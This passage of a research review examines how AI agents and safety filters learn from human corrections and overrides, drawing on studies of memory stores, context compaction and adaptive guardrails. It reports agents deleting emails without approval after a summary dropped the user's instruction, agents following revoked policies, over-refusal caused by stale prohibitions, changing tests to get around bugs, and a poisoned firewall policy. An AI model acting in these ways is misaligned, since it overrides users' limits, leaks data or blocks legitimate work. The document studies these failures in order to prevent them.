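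The training method that Singh and colleagues describe is less fragile here because it uses skill twice, once inside the formula and once as a weight on each record. When the two scores start equal, each clinician's influence on them is proportional to β². The drug is then favored by about 79 to 28 with the first estimate and 54 to 28 with the second. The drawback is that even more depends on estimating κ correctly.

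The system estimates κ and R together, by alternating between two steps:

1. It holds the reward model fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well the reward model predicts that clinician's choices.
2. It holds the capability estimates fixed and retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the clinicians it now considers capable.

It then repeats both steps. This works only if clinicians differ in skill, since otherwise the system can't distinguish a bad recommendation from a difficult one. In an example with made-up rates, experienced doctors override the drug recommendation 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The framework treats the 15% as a sign of how often the recommendation is wrong and attributes the other 65 percentage points to a gap in skill.

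The formula cannot explain that 80%. If the drug really is the better choice, R(a′) − R(r) is negative, and the formula gives every clinician, however unskilled, less than a 50% chance of overriding. It treats lack of skill as randomness, whereas clinicians who lack confidence all lean towards referral. So in addition to using the weights, the system has to identify these overrides as capability overrides and largely leave them out when it trains the reward model.

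### When the discounted reviewer is right

Clinicians don't label their overrides "capability" or "judgement", so the system has to infer the type. Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that estimates the probability of each type from four clues: how the clinician's alternative differs from the recommendation, the clinician's past overrides, what capable colleagues do in similar cases, and any stated reason. The charts that Slight and colleagues checked suggest that stated reasons will often mislead the classifier. The classifier also depends on the reward and capability models, which in turn depend on it, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the three settle on a stable answer.

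A more serious problem is that the system may treat justified disagreement as incompetence. Suppose an experienced doctor notices that the drug is harming a group of patients whom the system does not distinguish from others, and she declines it for them every time. The reward model predicts that she will accept, so its predictions keep failing and the system lowers its estimate of her capability. If κ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, each new objection counts for 0.9 instead of 2.3. The system therefore learns less from her the more consistently she objects, and it comes to rate colleagues who go along with the current model as more capable.

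Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this circular process could settle on the clinicians' shared bias. They also warn that favouring capable reviewers amplifies any error those reviewers share, including unjustified differences in how they treat patients from different backgrounds. Their safeguard is to check the trained reward model against patients' outcomes in cases kept out of training. If the actions it rates more highly are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about which reviewers are capable.

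Those assumptions come from credentials, specialty and years of experience, which may be poor guides. Slight and colleagues found that 42% of the overrides by staff physicians were inappropriate, compared with 18% of those by nurses. The sample covered only the clinicians with the highest override rates, the groups may have seen different patients, and the differences between staff groups were not statistically significant. Still, the result does not support trusting senior staff more by default. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, residents (doctors in training) overrode 64% of alerts and faculty 56%, a much smaller difference by seniority than in the illustration by Singh and colleagues.

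Even the framework's example of good judgement is doubtful. It has an experienced doctor reject the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is high. But *Early administration of SGLT2 inhibitors in hospitalized patients* (Mazzotta, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these drugs lower the risk of high potassium and that patients who already have it may be able to take them safely in the long term. Some other heart-failure drugs can raise potassium, so the doctor may be applying a caution meant for those. Unless the patient has other reasons to avoid the drug, the system would give full weight to an expert's mistake.

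The framework has no test results yet, though Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way. They developed it at the company Altitude during a live deployment in clinics with outcome-based payment. They also conclude that a company that records overrides from the first day gains a compounding advantage. Altitude already does this, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Their reward score mixes clinical value with the economics of the payment contract. A system meant to learn what is safe for patients would need to keep the two separate, or a change of contract could change which care it scores as good.

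Overrides still should not all count equally, since weighting them equally is how suppression bias arises. But a low weight in training is no reason to ignore an objection. If a clinician reports that a recommendation is harming patients, someone should investigate, whatever κ the system has assigned to that clinician.

### What later records could reveal

For the general question of whether SGLT2 inhibitors help people with heart failure, randomised trials are much better evidence than the choices of 50 clinicians. Overrides are more useful for questions the trials leave open, such as which patients are exceptions and why clinicians don't follow the advice. Each explanation predicts something different in later records:

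- If the advice was wrong for a group of patients, those who took the drug should do no better than similar patients who didn't, or should have more side effects.
- If the file was incomplete, the missing fact may turn up in another record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used records of earlier doses to identify false allergy warnings.
- If time was short, the drug should appear in the chart a few weeks later.
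- If a protocol or an insurer stood in the way, overrides should cluster by clinic or insurer and drop when the rule changes.
- If the clinician lacked confidence, overrides should become rarer when the recommendation comes with practical help.

The last prediction is the easiest to test properly. A clinic could give the extra help to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compare override rates between the two halves. If the rate fell only in the half that got help, the reluctance was probably about carrying out the advice.

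Patient outcomes are harder to interpret. Doctors may decline a drug for their sickest patients, who would have done worse anyway. A patient who is hospitalized while waiting for a cardiologist might have been admitted even on the drug. Singh and colleagues therefore call for statistical methods that compare similar patients, but these can adjust only for recorded differences. Patients also change insurers or get care elsewhere, which can leave gaps in their records. Hospital admissions and deaths usually reach the record, but a slow decline may not, so the outcome check is weakest at detecting gradual harm.

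Once the system has stopped making a recommendation, there may be no new outcomes to check. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-scoring recommendations on test cases, comparing the system with clinical guidelines, and tracking what it no longer recommends.

### Repairing the part that failed

Much of this guesswork arises because the clinical system combines everything into one score. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which experts can see where a decision went wrong. PolicyGuard, built at Fujitsu Research of India, checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating policies. It turns each policy into a logical rule and a few true-or-false questions. A language model answers the questions from the contract's text, and a separate program applies the rule to the answers.

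For example, one rule concerns definitions of confidential information that are too broad. Two of its questions are whether the definition covers spoken information and whether someone must confirm that information in writing for it to count as confidential. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the program flags the clause.

When a lawyer disagrees with a result, the error can lie in the extracted fact, in the rule, or in applying the rule to this particular contract. The lawyer finds out which and makes the narrowest repair that fixes it. Malik and colleagues describe one case of each kind:

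- **The extracted fact was wrong.** A question asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure". The policy had no such time limit, so the model could miss a valid marking requirement. The reviewers reworded the question to ask whether the disclosing party had to mark the information, and left the rule alone.
- **The rule was wrong.** The model had answered every question correctly, but the rule combined the answers in a way that flagged an acceptable clause. The reviewers simplified the rule and tested it on several differently built clauses as well as the disputed one. They kept the questions they had removed from it, because other rules still used them.
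- **The case was an exception.** The rule had worked as intended, but after reading the whole contract the lawyers decided that the clause needed no action. They recorded an exception for that contract and didn't change the rule, since a narrower version might miss real problems in later contracts.

In the last case, the system should learn nothing general from the override. If it had adjusted a score after every disagreement, it would have weakened a sound rule.

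Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 475 decisions, covering 95 policies and five real contracts. Its average accuracy was 93.4%. The same language model reached only 73% to 76% when it was given just the policy and the contract and asked for a verdict, which is worse than the 86.5% that comes from calling everything compliant. PolicyGuard found between 66% and 96% of violations, depending on the contract. These figures describe the whole system at one company. Malik and colleagues present the three repairs as case studies and do not measure how much such repairs improve later decisions.

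A doctor's overall judgement of a patient does not always break down into true-or-false questions, but parts of it do, as in the potassium example. A pharmacist could check a rule such as "do not start this drug when potassium is above 5.5" against the evidence and correct it without changing the other rules.

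## How can a model with fixed weights learn from corrections?

PolicyGuard relies on lawyers to find and rewrite faulty rules. An agent with fixed weights can also write its own lesson from a correction, keep it in external memory and look it up in similar cases.

Tablan and colleagues tested this approach at their simulated bank. They work for The Memory Company and used its product Spark, a shared memory service for AI agents.

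### From a finished case to a stored rule

Suppose the insurance broker's agent followed the same procedure after the reviewer rejected its email. The lesson would go through five steps:

1. The episode ends, because the agent has finished or the reviewer has stopped it.
2. Feedback arrives, either as an outcome verdict or as a correction. With a correction, the software also compares what the agent did with what it should have done.
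3. The agent rereads the conversation with the feedback and writes one WHEN–THEN rule. The WHEN part has to include something observable that separates this case from similar ones, such as the colleague not being assigned to the claim. If the agent knows only that it failed, it may write only a warning about what to avoid.
4. Software checks the rule. It refuses any rule that omits a decisive detail, such as a product name or an amount, and lists what is missing. Other filters reject malicious or low-value entries and merge duplicates.
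5. A later agent finds the rule by searching. Each entry includes a question that a future agent might ask, for example "May I send a client's policy details to a colleague?"

The agent has to run the search itself. A reminder with the customer's first message prompts it to search before it responds, and again if the situation changes.

The agent can save lessons only after the episode ends, because it doesn't find out until then whether it did the right thing. If it saved them mid-conversation, it could record a mistake it was confident about, and later agents could repeat it. In the experiment, the software acknowledged early attempts to save a lesson but stored nothing.

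The bank's official policy outranks memory whenever the two conflict. This makes sense because a lesson comes from a single case and may be wrong or out of date, while a policy document normally has an owner who can correct it for everyone. The drawback is that a stored correction can't fix a bad policy, so someone with authority over the policy has to change it.

Stored rules can also conflict with each other. When a new case looks like an old one but needs a different action, the agent may record the boundary between them by merging the two rules into one with two branches: IF the colleague is assigned to the claim THEN send the details; IF not THEN leave them out.

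### What the agents learned at the simulated bank

The agents went through all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. Every agent, with or without memory, could search the bank's policy documents, so the stored lessons could help only by adding to what that search provided. The stores began empty. In two further tests, each model read the finished store that the other had built from corrections.

| Model | Source of lessons | Single-trial success | Tasks solved at least once | Retention |
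|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet 5's store | 0.289 | 51 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's store | 0.314 | 46 | 0.78 |

Mistral Large, the weaker model, improved much more with corrections than with verdicts. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and only five with verdicts. An agent that usually fails can't learn much from verdicts, since they mostly confirm that it failed, but a correction supplies the action it was missing. At a success rate of 6.4%, a verdict carries about 0.34 bits, by the formula used earlier for approvals.

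Retention is the chance that a task solved in one round is solved again in the next. The baseline is the retention rate of agents without memory, which solve some tasks again because easy tasks tend to succeed every time. Mistral Large's retention was 65% with corrections, barely above its 61% without memory, but 88% with verdicts. This may be because verdicts mostly preserved solutions the model had found for itself, while corrections helped it through tasks at the edge of its ability. Sonnet 5's retention, however, was 83% with corrections and 70% without memory.

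Lessons also transferred between the models. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's lessons than with its own, and Sonnet 5 gained from rules written by a much weaker model. With the other's lessons, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had. There were 49 such tasks for Mistral Large but only seven for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5's figure is very uncertain. An organisation could therefore replace its model and keep at least some of what reviewers had taught the old one, though wrong lessons would carry over too.

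### A task that fails once and then passes three times

Mistral Large failed task 012 on all four attempts without memory and all four with verdicts. With corrections, it failed the first attempt, received the right sequence of actions, and passed the next three.

The benchmark's reliability score, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from those recorded, all succeeded. If c of n attempts succeeded, a task scores

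pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For task 012, c is 3 and n is 4:

| k | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 / 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

At k = 4 the task scores the same as one the agent never solved. The formula also ignores order, so an agent that passed three times and then failed would get the same scores, although it would seem to be getting worse. Mistral Large's average pass^4 over all tasks was 0.031 in all three conditions: no memory, verdicts and corrections. In each condition it solved three tasks in all four rounds, though not the same three. Tablan and colleagues therefore use the retention rate to measure consistency after a lesson has been stored.

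The zero still matters for safety because it fairly reflects what happened to the first customer. An agent that learns only from finished cases must make a mistake before anyone can correct it.

### Lessons or stored answers?

The store did partly just hold answers to repeated tasks, since the agent copied the correct actions into its rules word for word. But the agent still had to recognise the situation in a new conversation, and it often failed to use the stored rules. With corrections, Mistral Large failed 88 tasks in the first round, received the solution to each, and later solved 23 of them (26%) at least once. Without memory, it failed 91 in the first round and later solved seven (8%). For Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 51% with corrections and 24% without memory.

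Besides the changing customers and the transfer between models, Tablan and colleagues offer another argument that the model isn't just reusing cached answers. A stored answer would have no effect on a task it didn't match, but a general rule could be wrongly applied to a similar task. With corrections, Mistral Large failed 3 of the 13 tasks it could solve without memory, and wrongly applied rules might explain those failures. Chance could also explain them, so this argument is weak.

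The first round is better evidence, and it partly supports the objection. By the end of that round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet with corrections, Mistral Large solved only nine tasks in the first round, up from six without memory, and Sonnet 5 solved 26, up from 22. Lessons from one task evidently helped little with the others. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task mostly depends on its own rule. They may be right, but then the experiment shows only that agents can learn to handle situations that recur, not that they can learn more broadly what the bank considers acceptable.

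The feedback was also always correct, because an automatic evaluator supplied it. Human reviewers make mistakes, and Spark's instructions could make those mistakes hard to undo. Once a rule is labelled "verified", the agent must not contradict it, weaken it or rate it as incorrect for being too strict. That is reasonable if the evaluator is perfect, but if a tired reviewer had rejected a harmless email, the same instructions would keep the agent from correcting the resulting over-refusal. Some safety filters instead attach a confidence score to each rule.

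Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, so their intervals don't cover variation between runs, and they tested verdicts on only one model. They also have a commercial interest in the result, though they have released their data and code.

The biggest limitation for safety is how the experiment measures success. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the right state, so an agent that does nothing and an agent that closes the wrong customer's account get the same failing score. The experiment measures whether agents follow the correct procedure, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean less harm.

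### Other ways to store feedback as text

Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a commercial assistant that improved on new questions. In its example, the assistant recommends a date function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, the one its users prefer. An expert points this out, and the assistant stores the comment. Later, when someone asks how to calculate the difference between two dates, it gives an answer that works in PostgreSQL.

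With 32 such comments, the assistant's score for meeting experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions it had not seen. This is better evidence of generalisation than the bank experiment, but the test was easier in some respects. Databricks wrote the comments from a defined set of expectations and used a language model to grade answers against expert expectations. A preference such as "use PostgreSQL" also applies to many questions, whereas most of the bank's rules mattered for only one task.

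Databricks identifies two difficulties with this kind of learning. The first is deciding which questions a correction applies to, since the PostgreSQL comment should affect answers about databases but not about drawing charts. The second is deciding which part of the system to change, since the fault may lie in the search for documents or in the written answer. In a separate article, Databricks warns that a larger memory isn't automatically better, because the system can learn the wrong lessons from poor records and a larger memory is harder to search.

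In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) had models turn criticism into notes saved in text files. Before each task, the model lists the files, picks relevant ones by name and reads them. Over a sequence of 12 mixed tasks, mainly writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 without them. Another language model supplied both the criticism and the scores. People can read and edit the files. Gallego expects that choosing files by name may stop working well when there are thousands of them.

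Gallego's instructions call for general principles and discourage concrete examples, while Spark's require exact values. General notes may apply to more cases, but they are also easier to apply where they don't fit.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when users' preferences change. Its system, PAHF, keeps separate notes on each user. It asks a question before acting if a request is unclear and its notes don't help, and it accepts corrections afterwards. The researchers let agents learn simulated users' preferences and tested them, then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. The table gives success rates in the two tests, during which the agents received no feedback.

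| How the agent learned | Household tasks, first test | Household tasks, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that learned only by asking did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. The first agent already had a note, so it saw nothing unclear and stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, asking still helped after the change, so old notes don't always do more harm than good.

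Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on how many mistakes such an agent should make. Up to a constant factor, the expected number is at most

K + γ × T × m^(−k)

- T is the number of tasks.
- K is the maximum number of times the user's preferences change.
- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks in which the request is unclear.
- k is the number of questions the agent may ask about an unclear request.
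- m is the number of possible answers to each question, which the formula assumes divide the possibilities evenly.

If 200 of 1,000 tasks are unclear and each question has four possible answers, the second term is 200 with no questions, 50 with one and 12.5 with two. Each change of preference adds one mistake, because the agent fixes its note after the first correction. Without corrections, an agent could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The derivation assumes that the agent updates its note correctly and then uses it. In the household test, the agent with both kinds of feedback still failed almost a third of the time.

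The household result matters for any agent that asks for human review only when its memory has no answer. If the broker's agent has an old note that a colleague is allowed to see a client's file, it won't ask again after that colleague moves to another team, so the review that would have shown the note was outdated never happens.

### How a rule drops out of a long session

A rule can also disappear while the agent is working. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without it.

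In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before the conversation was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

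Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) applied Claude Code's summarising prompt to the instruction files of 20 real projects. The summaries kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

Summaries may lose fewer constraints in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and reported that summaries preserved 81% of users' constraints. Wang and colleagues' test was harder because they usually stated a constraint once, at the start of a very long history. Even in the real sessions, summaries lost about 37% of the instructions that put something out of scope, and many safety rules are of that kind.

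Wang and colleagues raised retention of constraints above 90% by extracting them, storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. This is a good argument for external memory, provided the agent retrieves the right rules.

Ordinary search can miss applicable rules because it retrieves text that resembles the query, and "Send the accident report to marketing" doesn't look much like a rule about insurance details. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested 50 customer-service queries, with about 12 applicable rules each on average. Keyword search returned 49% of the applicable rules in its top 50 results, and a search based on similar meaning returned 91%. Their method, which puts every applicable rule first, returned all of them, but it identified applicable rules by the same topic labels that defined them in the test. A real system with imperfect labels would do worse.

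### Outdated rules and careless rewriting

Search can also return a rule that no longer applies. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. The researchers could measure how agents acted when a search returned a policy marked as revoked in two of the systems, one that returned it by default and one that did so after they turned off a built-in filter. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials.

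Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't identify which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the agents saw them reduced it to zero, but a filter works only if revoked entries are marked correctly. When Shen and colleagues announced the change in ordinary prose, as a reviewer might, no system recorded the revocation in more than six of the nine scenarios.

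An outdated prohibition causes the opposite problem, over-refusal. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six stored memories and let them check the sources of two. One memory prohibited a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition. Agents checked that memory only about a fifth of the time, and about three quarters of their decisions followed the old rule. A one-sentence instruction corrected most of these decisions by telling agents to prioritize checking memories that limit an action they are considering.

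Deleting old entries can damage the store. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews related entries whenever a new fact arrives and may keep, rewrite or delete them. The model also deleted facts about other subjects that the new information didn't affect. *TEPA* (2026) describes a safer approach, which moves contradicted entries out of ordinary search but keeps them for audits.

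A stored lesson can also lose the record of who it came from. If an assistant suggests that a colleague should have access to a file and the user never agrees, the assistant's memory may later present the suggestion as the user's decision. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found errors of this type in 48 of 49 combinations of models and memory-writing methods. Labelling each memory with the authority of its source cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero in their full test and barely changed success on legitimate tasks.

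Finally, lessons can get worse as a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then updated its written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles together, it still solved all 19.

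Part of the problem was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. In simulated household work, the agent then misapplied lessons from one type of task to a related type, when only one of the two required cleaning an object before putting it in place. The broker's rule could lose its condition in the same way, changing from "check that the colleague is assigned to the client" to "don't email insurance details". Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and rewriting them only selectively. If the broker kept the rejected email and the reviewer's reason with the rule, someone could restore the missing condition.

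## How can a safety filter learn local norms from a few unreliable reports?

An agent can have the right rule in its memory and still break it. A guardrail can stop the action, but most guardrails apply one general definition of harm, which may not fit a particular broker's rules about client files.

Kim and colleagues built LiSA, a system that adapts a safety filter to local rules of this kind. The filter is a small language model that reads a proposed action and outputs "allow" or "refuse". LiSA keeps the filter's weights fixed and changes only a memory of written rules, which it builds from users' reports of the filter's mistakes.

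### From reports to rules

Suppose the insurance broker puts LiSA between its agent and its email system. LiSA then repeats the same cycle every day:

1. **The filter decides.** For each message, LiSA searches its memory and gives the filter up to two broad rules and two local ones. The filter states whether each rule applies before it answers. If the search finds no usable rule, the filter decides as it would have without LiSA.
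2. **Users report mistakes.** Each report contains the case and the decision that the user thinks was right.
3. **A larger model writes broad rules.** At the end of the day, it turns the new reports into at most three rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse".
4. **Software merges similar rules.** It groups rules with similar meanings, keeps the most typical wording in each group and adds up the evidence.
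5. **Software writes local rules where reports conflict.** It groups similar cases. If a group contains at least one case to allow and one to refuse, it fills in a template with the details that differ.

The software never rewords a rule when merging, so the rule's conditions don't gradually disappear, as they can when a model keeps rewriting its own lessons.

One broad rule from the experiments lets people in confidential roles share general or public information, such as event schedules, if they disclose nothing protected. Such a rule helps with many cases that nobody has reported, but it can also be wrong about many of them. To calculate the most that local rules could gain, Kim and colleagues multiply the share of all cases that a broad rule covers by the share of those cases that need the opposite decision. If a rule covers 10% of messages, local rules can correct at most 3% of all messages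 when 30% of the covered messages need the opposite decision, and at most 0.2% when only 2% do. LiSA therefore writes local rules only where reports conflict.

The quality of a local rule depends on the differences it lists. For the cases about a friend who attended a lecture, the software found a useful difference in the type of event. But it also listed as "decisive" that Emily expressed concern in one case while Sarah shared her growing fears in another. That difference has almost no bearing on whether the message was acceptable, and the filter might rely on it later.

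Merging rules can also go wrong, because two rules may sound alike but cover different cases. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules for coding agents from their past failures, sets a stricter standard, under which a general rule may absorb a specific one only if it covers the same cases, restricts no additional legitimate work and preserves the exceptions. One of its rules prohibits changing a test to get around a bug, unless the task is to correct the test, so any rule that absorbs it must keep that exception.

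### How much evidence a rule needs

A single report is weak grounds for a general rule. *SafeCoEvo*, for example, forbids changing its guard policy when one false alarm or one miss is the only evidence. LiSA uses a confidence score instead of a fixed prohibition:

confidence = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

Here s is the number of cases that support the rule and c is the number that contradict it. The Beta distribution describes which values of the rule's true accuracy are plausible given those counts, if every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. The 5% quantile is a cautious estimate, because the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being higher. When c = 0, this estimate equals 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

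Kim and colleagues let the filter see a broad rule only if its confidence is at least 0.55:

| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Raw accuracy | Confidence | Does the filter see the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | 75% | 0.56 | Yes |

Raw accuracy can't distinguish a rule that has worked once from one that has worked ten times, but the confidence score can.

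The threshold is less strict than it may seem. Kim and colleagues prove that the expected error rate of any rule that passes is at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05 = 0.50, the error rate of a coin toss. The same Beta distribution gives a better estimate for a rule with five supporting cases and no contradictions, which has an expected error rate of one in seven.

Both figures are reliable only if every supporting case tests the rule, and LiSA's initial count doesn't ensure this. LiSA compares a new rule's recommendation with all the reports from that day, whatever they were about. Suppose nine reports arrive and eight of them say that the filter should have refused. A new rule against emailing insurance details then starts with eight supporting cases and one contradicting case, even if only one report concerned insurance. The rule's confidence is 0.61, so the filter can use it the next day. If two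 rules from the same day later merge, the software adds their totals and so counts the same reports twice. This may be how one published rule reached 170 supporting cases in a simulated stream of 500 cases, where only the filter's mistakes led to reports.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a later system, counts evidence more carefully. It writes each rule as an exact condition, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external", so a program can count only the cases that meet the condition. VEPA also rejects any update in which two rules could give opposite decisions on the same action. A rule takes effect once the median estimate of its error rate is 5% or less, which requires 13 supporting cases if there are no contradictions and about 32 if there is one.

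This precision requires a language model to first convert each message into fixed fields, such as the recipient's affiliation, and the model can make mistakes. A norm that depends on something outside those fields, such as whether a colleague is on a particular claim, can't become a rule until someone adds a field for it. The count includes the cases that inspired the rule, which can make the rule look more reliable than it is, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

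### How well LiSA learned in simulation

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. In PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, the filter had to judge whether it was appropriate to share a piece of information, and both sets include ambiguous situations. AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that someone might give an agent. The filter judged 50 or 60 cases a day, for ten days on the privacy sets and five on AgentHarm. Each evening LiSA received every case the filter had got wrong, and the researchers then tested it on held-out cases.

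They measured performance with the F1 score, which takes both kinds of error into account. For refusals it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases that the filter rightly refused, FP the number it wrongly refused and FN the number it wrongly allowed. The researchers calculated the same score for "allow" decisions and averaged the two. A filter that refused everything in an evenly split test would score 0.67 on refusals, zero on "allow" decisions and 0.33 overall, so LiSA couldn't do well simply by blocking more.

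The table shows the average final score on the three sets, including runs in which the researchers made some of the reports wrong.

| Method | What it keeps from the reports | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A safety checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Individual corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
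| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and local rules, with a confidence check | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

ReasoningBank was the best alternative to LiSA when all the reports were correct, but its performance fell the most when some were wrong. It can turn one wrong report into a general rule that affects many later decisions, whereas in Synapse a wrong report affects only similar cases. ReasoningBank normally learns from successes too, but Kim and colleagues left that part out because users report only failures. Their version is therefore close to LiSA without its local rules and confidence check.

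Removing parts of LiSA shows what each one contributes:

| Version | All reports correct | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| Raw accuracy in place of the confidence score | No result given | 0.883 |
| No confidence check | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| No local rules | 0.931 | No result given |
| Neither | 0.925 | No result given |

When reports are correct, local rules account for most of the gain, and the confidence check barely changes the average, though it roughly halves the variation between runs. When a fifth of the reports are wrong, the check matters much more, and without it LiSA does no better than ReasoningBank, even with its local rules.

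LiSA also needs a capable model to write the broad rules. When the small filter model wrote them, the score with correct reports fell from 0.962 to 0.915.

LiSA did less well when Nguyen and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on LiSA, tested it on other safety and security cases. LiSA scored 0.80, AGrail 0.78 and VEPA 0.86. When 10% of the feedback was wrong, LiSA scored 0.76, AGrail 0.77 and VEPA 0.81. The comparison somewhat favoured VEPA because it included only cases that VEPA's own rules covered, but that doesn't explain why LiSA's large lead over AGrail nearly vanished. After LiSA's updates, 8.5% of previously correct decisions were wrong, compared with 3.8% after VEPA's.

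### Wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking

A mistaken lesson can make the filter too permissive or too restrictive. A permissive mistake can last longer because staff notice blocked emails more readily than clients notice leaks. The leaks it allows also can't be taken back, whereas staff can still send a blocked email later.

*WAPP* (2026) studied a firewall that learns from live traffic what a website should accept. In a pilot without protection against bad data, the learned policy blocked all ten test attacks when its training data was clean. When 1% of the data was malicious, the policy was fully compromised but still raised no false alarms, so user complaints would not have revealed that it had become too permissive.

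The relative costs suggest how sure a filter should be before it follows a permissive rule. Let L be the cost of wrongly allowing a message, B the cost of wrongly blocking one, and p the probability that allowing is right. Allowing has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × L < p × B, or

p > L / (L + B)

If a leak harms the broker nine times as much as a delayed email, p must exceed 0.9. In an emergency department, a blocked record might delay treatment, so B could be larger than L, and the threshold for p would then be below one half.

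LiSA can express this difference because it has one threshold for permissive rules and another for restrictive ones. Higher thresholds require many more reports:

| Threshold | Supporting cases needed, with no contradictions |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 58 |

The broker might keep 0.55 for restrictive rules and choose 0.90 for permissive ones. The filter would then learn quickly to block and slowly to allow, so people would face some unnecessary blocking in the meantime. With only a few reports a month on each subject, the filter might take years to learn a permissive rule.

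It is still unclear whether separate thresholds work in practice. Kim and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.55 and don't claim to have shown that they control the balance between the two errors. In their simulations, the remaining rules often had such high confidence that moving a threshold made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues also allowed separate settings but used the same ones for both.

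Another weakness is that the thresholds apply only to broad rules. The filter receives any relevant local rule, along with its counts, however little evidence supports it. Two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create a local rule, so one false report that a message should have been allowed, together with one genuine report of a leak, could produce a permissive local rule even if the broker had set the permissive threshold at 0.95.

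Another design provides better evidence for treating the two kinds of error separately. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) corrects a fixed safety classifier with small statistical models that use its internal state to estimate whether its verdict breaks the organisation's policy. One model handles "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by missing a violation, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by blocking something harmless. Two models matched the policy more often than a single shared model in all 60 comparisons. However, they learned from a large set of examples labelled by a language model, which is far more feedback than a few user reports.

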